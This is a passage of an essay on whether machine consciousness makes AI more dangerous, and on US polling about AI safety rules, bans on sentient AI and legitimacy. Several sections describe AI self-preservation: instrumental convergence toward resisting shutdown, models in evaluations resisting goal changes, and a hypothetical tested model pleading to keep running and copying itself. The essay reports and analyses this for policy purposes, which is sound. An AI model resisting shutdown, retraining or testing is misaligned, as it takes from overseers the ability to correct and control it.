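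VanRullen considers this only conceivable. Empathy may require consciousness, but it also requires abilities such as understanding what someone else is thinking. A system could feel its own pleasure and pain and still be indifferent to ours. Consciousness and empathy also didn't stop humans from building nuclear weapons.

Consciousness might instead make AI more dangerous by giving it interests of its own to defend. A system that enjoyed existing, or dreaded being switched off, would have a reason to resist shutdown. But an unconscious system could also have a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goal once it is turned off. This is an example of instrumental convergence. Salib and Goldstein cite evaluations in which existing AI models resisted attempts to change their goals. Feelings might add motives that nobody designed, such as a wish to escape pain, but a system doesn't need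 feelings to try to preserve itself.

Consciousness might also be necessary for the most advanced abilities, a hypothesis VanRullen calls "conscious supremacy". If general reasoning or learning by interacting with the world through a body required consciousness, AI companies would have to build conscious systems, knowingly or not, to reach the highest levels of intelligence. The most dangerous systems would then all be conscious, though the danger would still come from their abilities. If the hypothesis is true, unconscious systems will stop improving at some point, so each further advance would be evidence against it unless the systems are already conscious.

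VanRullen concludes that research on artificial consciousness can go ahead without much fear of raising extinction risk. He has some stake in this, since he has worked on AI with a global workspace, an architecture that one theory associates with consciousness. He also warns that such research carries other serious ethical risks, including creating systems that suffer.

### Conflict caused by mistreatment

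Consciousness could also affect danger through the way people respond to it. VanRullen describes a case in which people treat conscious AI systems as mindless tools and the systems turn on humanity in response. He also describes the reverse mistake, in which people think an unconscious chatbot is conscious and harm themselves or others for its supposed benefit.

Salib and Goldstein argue that conflict between humans and AI is likely even if AI feels nothing. Under current law an AI system is property. Its owner has an incentive to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals are even partly wrong, and the system has an incentive to prevent that. Each side therefore has reason to disable the other first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

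The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the structure, and a higher number is better for the side that receives it.

| What the other side does | Payoff for keeping the peace | Payoff for attacking | Payoff for keeping the peace if both sides can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Attacks | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whether the other side is peaceful (a payoff of 5 rather than 3) or attacks (1 rather than 0). Both therefore attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying peaceful. Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People could then pay an AI system in computing power for, say, a cancer drug. If years of such trade are worth 4 to each side, mutual peace is worth 7 to each, more than the 5 from attacking a peaceful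 opponent.

Attacking is still the best response to an attacker, so each side also needs to trust the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the same model and argues that AI systems currently have no reason to believe that people care about their welfare.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be arbitrarily shut down would be enough by itself, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful, and it would benefit AI only at people's expense. Trade benefits both sides if people still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people may, because an AI whose time is extremely valuable could gain by paying them to do its less valuable work. If people have nothing to sell, the gains from trade disappear and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

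Some experts worry that giving AI rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI rights and an off-switch are compatible, because courts already resolve conflicts between human rights.

The AI in the game doesn't need to feel anything. It resists shutdown because being shut down would keep it from achieving its goals, much as a corporation can resist bankruptcy without minding it. Consciousness would matter a great deal to whether people were wronging the AI, and a suffering system might have grievances that trade couldn't settle. But even a company certain that its AI felt nothing would have reason to think about how it treated the AI if it was capable and its goals conflicted with the company's.

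### What the public and researchers say

Most Americans don't share Russell's view that consciousness makes no difference to how dangerous AI is. In a May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. About half of each sample, chosen at random, rated this statement, and the margins of error are about 5 points for the public and 6 for the researchers. The empathy argument predicts that conscious AI would behave more morally towards humanity, but neither group reached a consensus on whether it would.

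People could have understood the statement about danger in two ways. They might have compared two systems with the same abilities and goals, only one of which has experiences. By Russell's argument, they should then have disagreed. Or they might have compared a typical conscious AI system with a typical unconscious one and assumed that the conscious one would be more advanced. In that case, agreeing is reasonable. The public was also more likely than researchers to think that AI needs subjective experience to do difficult jobs well, which would make a conscious system seem more capable.

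Other answers suggest that respondents pictured conscious AI as an agent. Large majorities of both groups agreed that AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions and behave honestly and fairly. In the 2007 study, responsibility was associated with agency, but the definition of subjective experience these respondents read covered only perceiving and feeling. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) notes that perceiving sentience in AI can affect how much agency people attribute to it, particularly the capacity to do harm.

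Unease may add to the effect. *Feeling robots and human zombies* considers whether humanlike robots disturb people because the robots appear to have a human mind. A disturbing machine isn't necessarily dangerous, but people rating an imaginary one on a five-point scale may not separate the two.

Some people think that AI can't be dangerous because it isn't conscious. After the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk from AI in 2023, researchers asked a new sample of Americans whether they agreed with it and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons given by the 31.2% who disagreed. Judging by the percentages, there were about 340 of them, and each could give several reasons.

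| Reason for rejecting the extinction statement, 2023 | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of harm, because it is not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
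| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The 5% is about 17 people, or under 2% of the whole sample. One of them thought AI had no reason to take over because "they don't experience actual emotion". Another said that AI was not "free-thinking enough to be dangerous", an argument about autonomy that might have nothing to do with feelings. Rethink Priorities counted both in the same category, so fewer than 17 people may have given lack of consciousness as their reason.

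This probably understates how many people connect the two beliefs. Respondents wrote short explanations, and someone who thinks machines need feelings to be dangerous might have written only that other problems are more urgent. The researchers also didn't categorise the reasons of people who agreed with the statement, some of whom may have feared AI because they expected it to become conscious.

### Sound reasoning and confused terms

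Arguments by Russell, VanRullen, and Salib and Goldstein support the position of people who fear AI but deny that it is conscious. It is unknown how many people reached this position through such arguments, because pollsters haven't asked. Many may be thinking about human misuse, which more of Quinnipiac's respondents chose as their greater concern in September 2026, and that worry has little to do with whether AI is conscious.

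A lack of feelings doesn't make an AI safe. A system that ranks possible actions by how well they serve a goal, as a chess program does, can choose harmful ones without any emotion. A philosopher might say that only a feeling being can really want something, but a system can rank actions this way whether or not it wants anything in that sense.

Another mistake VanRullen identifies is assuming that AI must be getting closer to consciousness because it is getting more intelligent. If this assumption were the main influence on people's beliefs, those most impressed by AI's abilities would tend both to fear it and to think it conscious. But in AIMS, people who saw more mind in AI saw slightly less threat, so other influences, such as trust, must be at least as strong.

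Much of the remaining disagreement is about what words like "consciousness" mean. Gray and colleagues placed consciousness in the experience group, but Malle points out that it was almost as closely connected to agency. He also describes a 2006 study in which it was grouped with memory and thought. In 2023, language models' self-awareness was similarly split among all three groups. When Dreksler and colleagues asked the public what consciousness requires, far more people chose self-awareness than subjective experience.

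*AI Development and Consciousness* (2025), published on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, from functional consciousness, which concerns what a system can do with information, such as monitoring itself or using what it perceives to guide its actions. Functional consciousness probably increases with intelligence and therefore matters for safety. Someone who says a conscious AI would be dangerous may mean an AI that understands its own situation and can plan around it, which is a sensible point that Russell could accept. They disagree with him only if they mean that having experiences would itself make the system more dangerous.

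Defining consciousness doesn't fully solve the problem. Respondents in the 2024 survey had a definition, and 59% still thought conscious AI more dangerous. The Corion experiments suggest why, since describing the assistant as sentient made people see more harm in AI only when they had to guess how autonomous it was. If the same is true of the 59%, most of them probably fear an AI with a will of its own and take feelings as a sign that it has one.

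## Which safety policies people support

Americans disagree about whether AI is conscious and how dangerous it is, but most want similar safety rules. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 24 to 27 September 2026, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Because the question mentioned slower development, it gives better evidence of support than a question that mentioned no drawback. Americans agree less on who should make the rules and whether to work with other countries. The hardest result to interpret is support for a ban on sentient AI, which was 69% in one survey and 31% in another.

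### Slowing AI without stopping it

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). It found that 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The majority existed before AI insiders issued their warnings in September, since the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the figure at 63% in February.

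CBS News summarized its September 2026 poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, which offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Even the second option is a conditional pause, so perhaps few of these respondents oppose AI permanently.

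A pause looks more popular when pollsters ask about it alone. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that had called for a six-month pause in 2023, found that just under two thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven, about twice the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll. Quinnipiac also offered the milder option of slowing down, which many people who would accept a pause probably prefer.

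Many Americans want both AI safety and a lead over China. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half must have held both views. The article notes that the poll doesn't show which goal they would put first, but an earlier Fox News poll made registered voters choose. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 wanted a careful approach and 2 in 10 wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox published that poll in December 2025, before much of the alarming news of 2026.

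### Where the parties agree and where they split

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the most detailed figures by party. The institute, which researches and polls on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. In most questions, respondents chose between two policies, each presented with the strongest objection to it. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%.

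Two other sources compare the parties on broader questions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) covers strict regulation. From 15 to 18 May, Fox News (2026) asked voters whether the United States should regulate AI in coordination with other countries or independently.

| Policy or opinion | Survey and fieldwork, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
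|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June | 88% | 83% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | AI Policy Institute, June | 84% | 83% |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June | 82% | 77% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June | 72% | 72% |
| Strict regulation of AI | Rutgers University, August | 62% | 57% |
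| Export controls on AI to adversaries | AI Policy Institute, June | 61% | 72% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% |
| Coordinate with other countries rather than act alone | Fox News, May | about 60% | about 40% |

The institute's sample included about 340 Republicans, so party gaps of 5 points could be due to chance. The gaps on the pace of AI and on working with other countries are real. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were also more likely to call economic growth and competition with China highly important, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm. About 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

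Support for foreign cooperation depends on how the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating with allies on standards, and 49% of Republicans supported it. Fox asked about cooperating with other countries, which could include China, and about 40% did.

Some of the institute's highest figures are probably inflated. The statement about an off switch had 86% support, but voters were not offered an alternative, and some may have agreed because people tend to agree with statements they are given. Majorities were smaller, though the margins were still wide, when voters had to choose between two options. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and standards led by government to standards led by companies by 62% to 24%. On 29 September 2026 President Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would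 take voluntary safety measures, including outside assessments of their models. Judging by the June figures, most voters would have preferred a requirement.

Age matters more than party in the institute's results. Among voters under 35, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. The age gaps on policy were smaller. In the youngest group, 74% supported an off switch, but only 50% preferred required review to a voluntary process. With roughly 200 to 400 people in each age group, these figures could be off by 5 to 7 points or more.

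Which age group is more worried about AI also varies between polls. AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about the speed of AI than people over 60. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, on a poll of registered voters before the 2026 midterm elections, found the reverse. Many young adults aren't registered to vote, so the samples differ, but young people's opinions may also be changing. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. I wouldn't base policy on either generation staying more cautious.

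The AI Policy Institute's report gives no results by education or religion. The closest evidence on religion comes from the 2025 study of end-of-world beliefs, which found that people who expected God to end the world were less willing to support extreme measures against global risks. Independent safety tests aren't an extreme measure, so that result doesn't show that religious people would oppose them.

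### Banning something few people think exists

The Sentience Institute found in November 2026 that 69% of Americans supported banning the creation of sentient AI, although only 17% thought any existing AI was sentient. These views are consistent because the ban concerns future AI, so the relevant belief is whether sentient AI is possible.

Even so, many supporters of the ban don't say that sentient AI is possible. In the late 2024 wave of AIMS, 35% of adults thought sentient AI could ever exist. The 69% figure for support leaves out people with no opinion. If they were about 11% of the sample, as they were on the threat questions in 2021, then about 61% of all adults support the ban. So at least a quarter of adults would support banning sentient AI even though they think it's impossible or aren't sure.

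Precaution could explain this. Someone unsure whether a machine could ever suffer, or whether a suffering machine would be dangerous, loses little by supporting a ban, which may prevent a disaster if sentient AI is possible. In May 2024, most of the public doubted that AI with subjective experience already existed, but 85% agreed with a statement in Dreksler and colleagues' survey that developers should start putting safeguards in place now. The statement didn't specify which risks or who faced them, so some people may have been thinking of risks unrelated to consciousness.

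The same survey found much less support for a ban than AIMS did, and precaution doesn't explain the gap. Only 31% agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Counting only those who agreed or disagreed, as AIMS does, raises support to 43%, still far below the 69% in AIMS. Dreksler and colleagues used Prolific, whose users see less threat from AI than other Americans, which may account for some of the difference. It may also be because their respondents rated several policies, including regulation, and so could express concern without supporting a ban.

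Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute asked people about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. The ban was chosen by 63% when the other option was no regulation, but by 21% when it was mandatory standards. AIMS respondents rate a ban on sentient AI without seeing any alternative, so the 69% who support it probably include many people who would accept strict rules instead.

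A second possible explanation is that people dislike technologies that blur the line between humans and machines. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 70% supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots/AIs, 71% a ban on AI-enhanced humans, and 72% a ban on robot-human hybrids. Fifty-nine percent opposed uploading human minds to computers. Worry about creating new conscious beings can't explain the support for banning AI-enhanced humans, who would be conscious anyway.

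But people who dislike the idea of conscious machines may still want to protect them. In the May 2024 survey, 49% of the public thought that an AI known to have subjective experience should have computing rights, such as access to energy and maintenance, compared with 35% of AI researchers. In AIMS, support for welfare standards to protect sentient AI was 51% in November 2026, down from 59% in 2021. If 69% support the ban and 49% reject welfare standards, at least 18% do both, and they are unlikely to want the ban for the machines' sake.

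Support for the ban might also reflect opposition to advanced AI in general. The 2023 supplement found almost as much support for banning AI smarter than humans (63%) and data centres large enough to train it (64%), so specifying sentience added little support. Broader opposition to AI is unlikely, however. *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (Center for Data Innovation, 2024) found that only 22% supported banning new research into AI, while 35% opposed a ban.

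Support for the sentience ban also hasn't risen with concern about the pace of AI. It was 69% in both the main 2023 wave of AIMS and 2026, while the share of Americans who said AI was moving too fast rose from 49% in AIMS in 2023 to 63% in Pew's February 2026 survey. The two pollsters used different panels, but both let people say they were unsure, and 14 points is a large difference. If people supported the ban mainly as a protest against AI, support should have grown too.

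The word "sentient" may suggest a machine with a will of its own. In the experiments with the fictional assistant Corion, people who read that it had feelings also assumed it was more autonomous. That would fit a November 2026 poll in which 85% of Americans agreed that robots/AIs in general should be subservient to humans. The most convincing explanation, I think, is that many people support the ban because they don't want machines that could refuse orders, and feelings are incidental. A pollster could test this by asking half a sample about banning "sentient" AI and the other half about banning AI that chooses its own goals, with strict regulation as an alternative in both cases.

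Some people agree with a survey statement whichever way it is worded, which adds a few points to measured support. In 2023, 71% of AIMS respondents supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. The two figures add up to 108%, so wording must account for about 8 points. An error of that size would still leave a majority in favor of the sentience ban.

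Supporters of a ban might also disagree about how to achieve it. AIMS measures support for a global ban, which would require cooperation between governments, but half of the voters in the May 2026 Fox News poll wanted the United States to act independently on AI.

### The public and AI researchers

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked members of the public and AI researchers to rate statements about AI with subjective experience. Each respondent rated a random half of the same 14 statements.

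| Statement about AI with subjective experience | American public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85% agree | 68% agree |
| Governments should regulate it immediately | 66% agree | 41% agree, 40% disagree |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agree, 31% disagree | 17% agree, 59% disagree |
| Governments should ban it | 31% agree, 41% disagree | 66% disagree |
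| Governments should never regulate it | 70% disagree | 78% disagree |

Researchers were at least as opposed as the public to leaving such systems permanently unregulated, but they were less cautious on every other measure. Among researchers, 78% rejected never regulating them and 41% wanted immediate regulation, so roughly a third or more may favour rules later or be undecided about when they should start.

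Different views of danger may explain part of the 24-point gap between the public and researchers in support for never building AI with subjective experience. The public was 13 points more likely to think that subjective experience would make AI more dangerous. Different forecasts don't explain the gap, because the two groups expected such AI at about the same time and researchers were less likely to rule it out.

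Researchers may also be defending their work, since a rule against building conscious AI could restrict the systems they study. Most members of the public would give up nothing. But researchers might also have noticed that enforcing the rule would require someone to recognise subjective experience in a machine. Both groups gave a median chance of 60% that we could tell if an AI had it. That estimate leaves a 40% chance that a company could break the rule without anyone, including the company, knowing.

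These answers predate the more capable systems of 2025 and 2026, and researchers may have become more cautious since then. The public figures come from people recruited on Prolific, so the gap between researchers and the country as a whole could be wider than the table shows.

### Risk, trust and support for regulation

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues tried to explain why some people want stricter regulation than others, using 1,099 responses to the 2023 AIMS supplement. They ran regressions to separate the effects of perceived risk, trust in government, trust in AI companies and trust in the technology itself.

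Even when trust was held equal, people who saw more risk were more supportive of regulation, including both milder measures, such as slowing development, and outright bans. People who trusted the government more also supported more regulation, while people who trusted AI companies and AI technology more supported less. Someone very worried about AI could therefore be reluctant to regulate it because they distrust the government, and someone only mildly worried could want strict rules because they distrust the companies.

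These links may not be causal. Supporting regulation might make people trust the agencies that would carry it out, or a general liking for government might produce both opinions.

Still, the results fit the 2026 polls. In September, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which should increase support for regulation. But 63% of voters in the Fox News poll doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle it, which should reduce support. "Independent" standards avoid both objections, which may be one reason 86% supported them. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute similarly found that people preferred decisions about advanced AI to be made by international and independent scientific organisations and national regulators, with technology companies in fourth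 place.

Changes in trust have not yet split the parties on regulation. According to Rutgers University, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Democrats, now the less confident party, want slightly more regulation, as Bullock and colleagues' results would predict, but the parties differ by only 5 points on strict regulation, compared with 12 points on confidence.

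### Present harms and extinction

Some people support AI regulation for reasons other than the risk of extinction. Hayadan's *The immediate risks of artificial intelligence are scarier than doomsday prophecies* describes University of Zurich research on more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. They feared the harms AI already causes more than the end of humanity. In experiments, participants read headlines about catastrophe, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

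That is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about whether such talk distracts legislators, who have limited time even if voters can worry about several things at once. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than months of news coverage.

People seem to care about protecting jobs as much as controlling AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,500 adults between 16 and 19 March 2026 and found that more wanted government policy to restrict the use of AI than to promote it. People who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want restrictions.

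Opposition to local data centres also depends on what safeguards come with them. Quinnipiac found 72% opposed to a new data centre in their community in September 2026, up from 65% in March. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57% chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative included safety requirements and protections for jobs, such as retraining.

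Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also brought up *The Terminator*. An independent safety test might reduce the chance of a disaster like the one in the film, but it wouldn't protect his job, because a perfectly safe self-driving truck would still take it.

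## What would make safety policy democratically legitimate

Most Americans want safety rules for AI, including many who disagree about whether it is conscious or how dangerous it is. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. A popular rule can still be illegitimate, for example if companies wrote it in private. A policy is democratically legitimate if people have reason to accept it as rightly made, even if they would have chosen something else. AI safety policy will bind both people who think the danger is a fantasy and people who think the machines have feelings, and neither group is likely to persuade the other soon.

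### Influence, results and procedure

Much of the theory comes from research on the European Union, whose laws apply to hundreds of millions of people who may not feel that they chose them. In 1999 the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' influence on a decision, through voting and representation. Output legitimacy comes from rules that solve the problems they address. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how officials turn the public's demands into decisions. They should be accountable, let citizens see what they are doing, and listen to organised groups.

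California's attempt to regulate AI in 2024 shows how complicated input legitimacy can be. Senate Bill 1047 would have set safety requirements for developers of large AI models. The AI Policy Institute wrote a poll about the bill with an economist who opposed it, so that neither side could slant the questions. According to *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, more than six in ten Californian voters supported the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Californians had elected both the legislators and the governor, so both could claim to represent them.

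It is hard to show that an AI safety policy has worked. If a law on drinking water works, fewer people fall ill. If a law prevents an AI catastrophe, the result looks the same as if there had never been any danger. Someone who had put the risk at 50% and someone who had put it at zero could both think they had been right. A safety policy can still earn trust through smaller results that sceptics can check. For example, testers might find that an unreleased model helps users break into hospital networks, and the company might then fix the problem.

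Colorado offers an example of fair procedure. The state had passed a law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a home. Labour and rights organisations then negotiated changes with their opponents in a working group. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that the members worked through disputes about liability, appeals and definitions, and that Governor Jared Polis announced unanimous support for a new framework.

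The law Colorado went on to pass is narrower than the old one. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), organisations that use these systems no longer have to complete a lengthy impact assessment or adopt a detailed risk management policy. People who wanted the stricter law lost a good deal. But insofar as the new law follows the framework, they know that groups on their side negotiated and agreed to it, which is a reason to accept the result even if they dislike it.

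Schmidt argues that the three kinds of legitimacy affect one another. In the journal version of her paper, *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2012), she suggests that people notice procedure mostly when it is bad, because corrupt or biased practices make them doubt everything else. If the public learned that AI companies could choose their own testers and suppress bad results, it would have reason to distrust the tests, no matter how many people had supported testing.

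### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

Fair procedure is easier when people don't have to settle their deepest disagreements first. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that a free society would always contain opposing religious and moral doctrines, and that a government could make everyone share one only by oppression. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) proposes that people could instead agree on principles of justice for their political institutions. A Catholic and an atheist might both support freedom of conscience, each for moral reasons from their own outlook.

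Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that suits each side's interests for now. A truce can collapse as soon as one side becomes strong enough to win, but people who support a principle on moral grounds have reason to keep it even when they could win. Rawls accepted that an overlapping consensus is often impossible until people's beliefs change.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, was more interested in agreements on particular decisions, which he called "incompletely theorized agreements" in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). People may want to protect endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can pass the same law without deciding who is right. Sunstein adds that people show mutual respect by not attacking one another's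 deepest commitments when a decision doesn't require it.

He also describes agreements that leave the details open. Legislators have often created agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "reasonable" or provide "a margin of safety", and left others to decide what those words require. The same could happen with a law that requires AI to be "safe".

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that researchers worried about near-term harms such as bias and those worried about the long-term effects of much more powerful systems could support some of the same policies without settling which concern mattered more. They also recognised that such agreements can be brittle or vague, and may be only a stopgap.

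### Independent testing and three supporters

A rule could require companies to give each powerful new model to outside testers before release, and let a regulator delay the release if the tests go badly. Part of this already exists in Illinois, which in 2026 became the first state to require a third-party audit of AI models. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* reports the Illinois requirement and criticizes the patchwork that separate state laws are producing. The table shows why three people with very different beliefs might support the rule.

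| Supporter | Reason for supporting tests | What the tests should look for | What would end their support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears extinction | No one may be able to recall a dangerous system after its release | Deceiving testers, resisting shutdown, copying itself | Letting companies release models that fail |
| Believes on religious grounds that machines can't be conscious | People are responsible for what they make and sell | Fraud, harm to children, chatbots posing as people or spiritual guides | A law that treats the model as a being with interests |
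| Worries about AI welfare | Companies have little incentive to look for suffering in their products | Signs of distress | Tests that deliberately cause distress, without limits |

None of them has to give up a belief. They can also share a reason unrelated to consciousness or extinction, which is that nobody should expose others to a serious risk without an independent check. We apply the same principle to new medicines. If all three accept it as a matter of fairness, their agreement is closer to Rawls's overlapping consensus than to a truce.

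Americans seem to find this kind of reason persuasive. Voice of the People (2024) reports that an argument for testing AI programs before use convinced 86% of survey respondents, including 89% of Democrats and 86% of Republicans. The argument was that AI could harm millions of people in ways we can't yet anticipate, and that the government shouldn't just react afterwards.

Test results would strain the agreement. Suppose testers tell a model that the company is about to replace it, and the model pleads to keep running and tries to copy itself to another computer. The person who fears extinction sees a system trying to escape control, the religious sceptic sees software that imitates human writing and has a security fault, and the welfare advocate sees a possible cry for help. All three can agree that the testers should report the behaviour and that the company should prevent the copying before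 release. They would disagree about why it happened, so the rule works best if it doesn't require the testers to explain why.

### Where agreement breaks

People find it much harder to agree on what to do with a system that some of them think is conscious. Most voters want powerful AI to have an off switch. Someone who thinks the system feels nothing sees using the switch as no different from turning off a washing machine, while someone who thinks it is conscious may see erasing it as a kind of killing.

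A law could avoid some of this conflict by letting operators stop any system immediately but requiring them to keep a copy, which would protect people from a dangerous system without destroying it. Retraining is harder to resolve because safety often requires developers to change a system's goals, and someone who regards the system as a person might call that brainwashing. No wording of the law would satisfy that person and still leave developers free to correct dangerous goals.

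A society could compromise on ownership by treating AI systems as property but protecting them from certain kinds of treatment, just as people can own dogs but the law forbids cruelty to them. That might satisfy someone who thinks an AI is conscious in the way a dog is, but not someone who thinks it is conscious in the way a human is and would see owning it as slavery.

Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Both laws also deny personhood to animals and to parts of the natural environment. Denying personhood to a horse does not imply that horses feel nothing, and a corporation is a legal person although nobody thinks it feels anything. Laws like these settle who can own property or sue, so people can support them whatever they believe about machine consciousness. They might want to keep AI under human control, or to stop companies from blaming their software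 for harm.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, goes further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and make people responsible for harm that AI systems cause. The practical provisions would work just as well without the declaration, which would take a side on a question that many Americans say they are unsure about. It would also remain law if scientists later found good evidence of sentience, unless legislators repealed it. Supporters can reply that laws often define terms for legal purposes only, and that a firm definition prevents a company from arguing in court that its AI acted of its own accord.

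Denying AI personhood is probably popular. Gault reports that only 31% of respondents to the November 2026 AIMS survey supported legal rights for AI. But safety can also be a reason to grant rights. Salib and Goldstein think letting advanced AI own property and make contracts would give it a reason to keep the peace, and laws like those in Idaho and Utah would rule that out. So two people who fear extinction could vote differently on personhood.

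Jacy Reese Anthis, who works on AIMS, told Gault that he expects a growing divide between people who care for AI and want to evolve alongside it and people who oppose it outright. If he is right, agreeing on testing would be easier now than later.

### A coalition against superintelligence

Some coalitions have formed without shared reasons. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who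 has advised the Vatican on AI.

Bannon, Rice and Benanti probably don't share a theory of what is wrong with superintelligence, but signing the statement doesn't require one. The statement also doesn't mention souls or consciousness, so a religious believer who is certain that machines feel nothing can sign it alongside someone who fears creating a machine that suffers. Faith leaders can also give their congregations reasons to support it that don't depend on a forecast of extinction, such as human dignity or the wrongness of building something nobody can control.

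But signatures are weak evidence of democratic support. The signatories chose themselves, and most of them don't formally represent anyone. Benanti's signature doesn't commit the Catholic Church, let alone its members. The statement also leaves the difficult decisions to others. A global ban would require governments to inspect one another's data centres, which nationalists may find harder to accept than the ban itself.

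The condition about public support is vague too, because nobody has said what level of support counts as strong or how to measure it. Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends so heavily on the alternative people are offered that a campaigner could show either strong support or strong rejection.

### How much poll answers can justify

If the choice of question can change the result that much, many respondents may not have thought about the subject, which is an objection to basing policy on polls. In their overview of public attitudes, Dreksler and colleagues value opinion research partly as a way to give people affected by AI a say in it, but they note that surveys are a limited form of participation. Respondents can't propose a different policy or question an expert.

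Pollsters can reduce the problem by showing people both sides before they answer. The Program for Public Consultation (2024) briefed respondents on proposed AI policies and had them evaluate strong arguments for and against each one. Experts from both sides had reviewed the text. Support was still high. The Fulcrum reports that 72% of respondents, including 67% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats, favoured requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions, to help with testing and audits. A federal agency for AI had 74% support.

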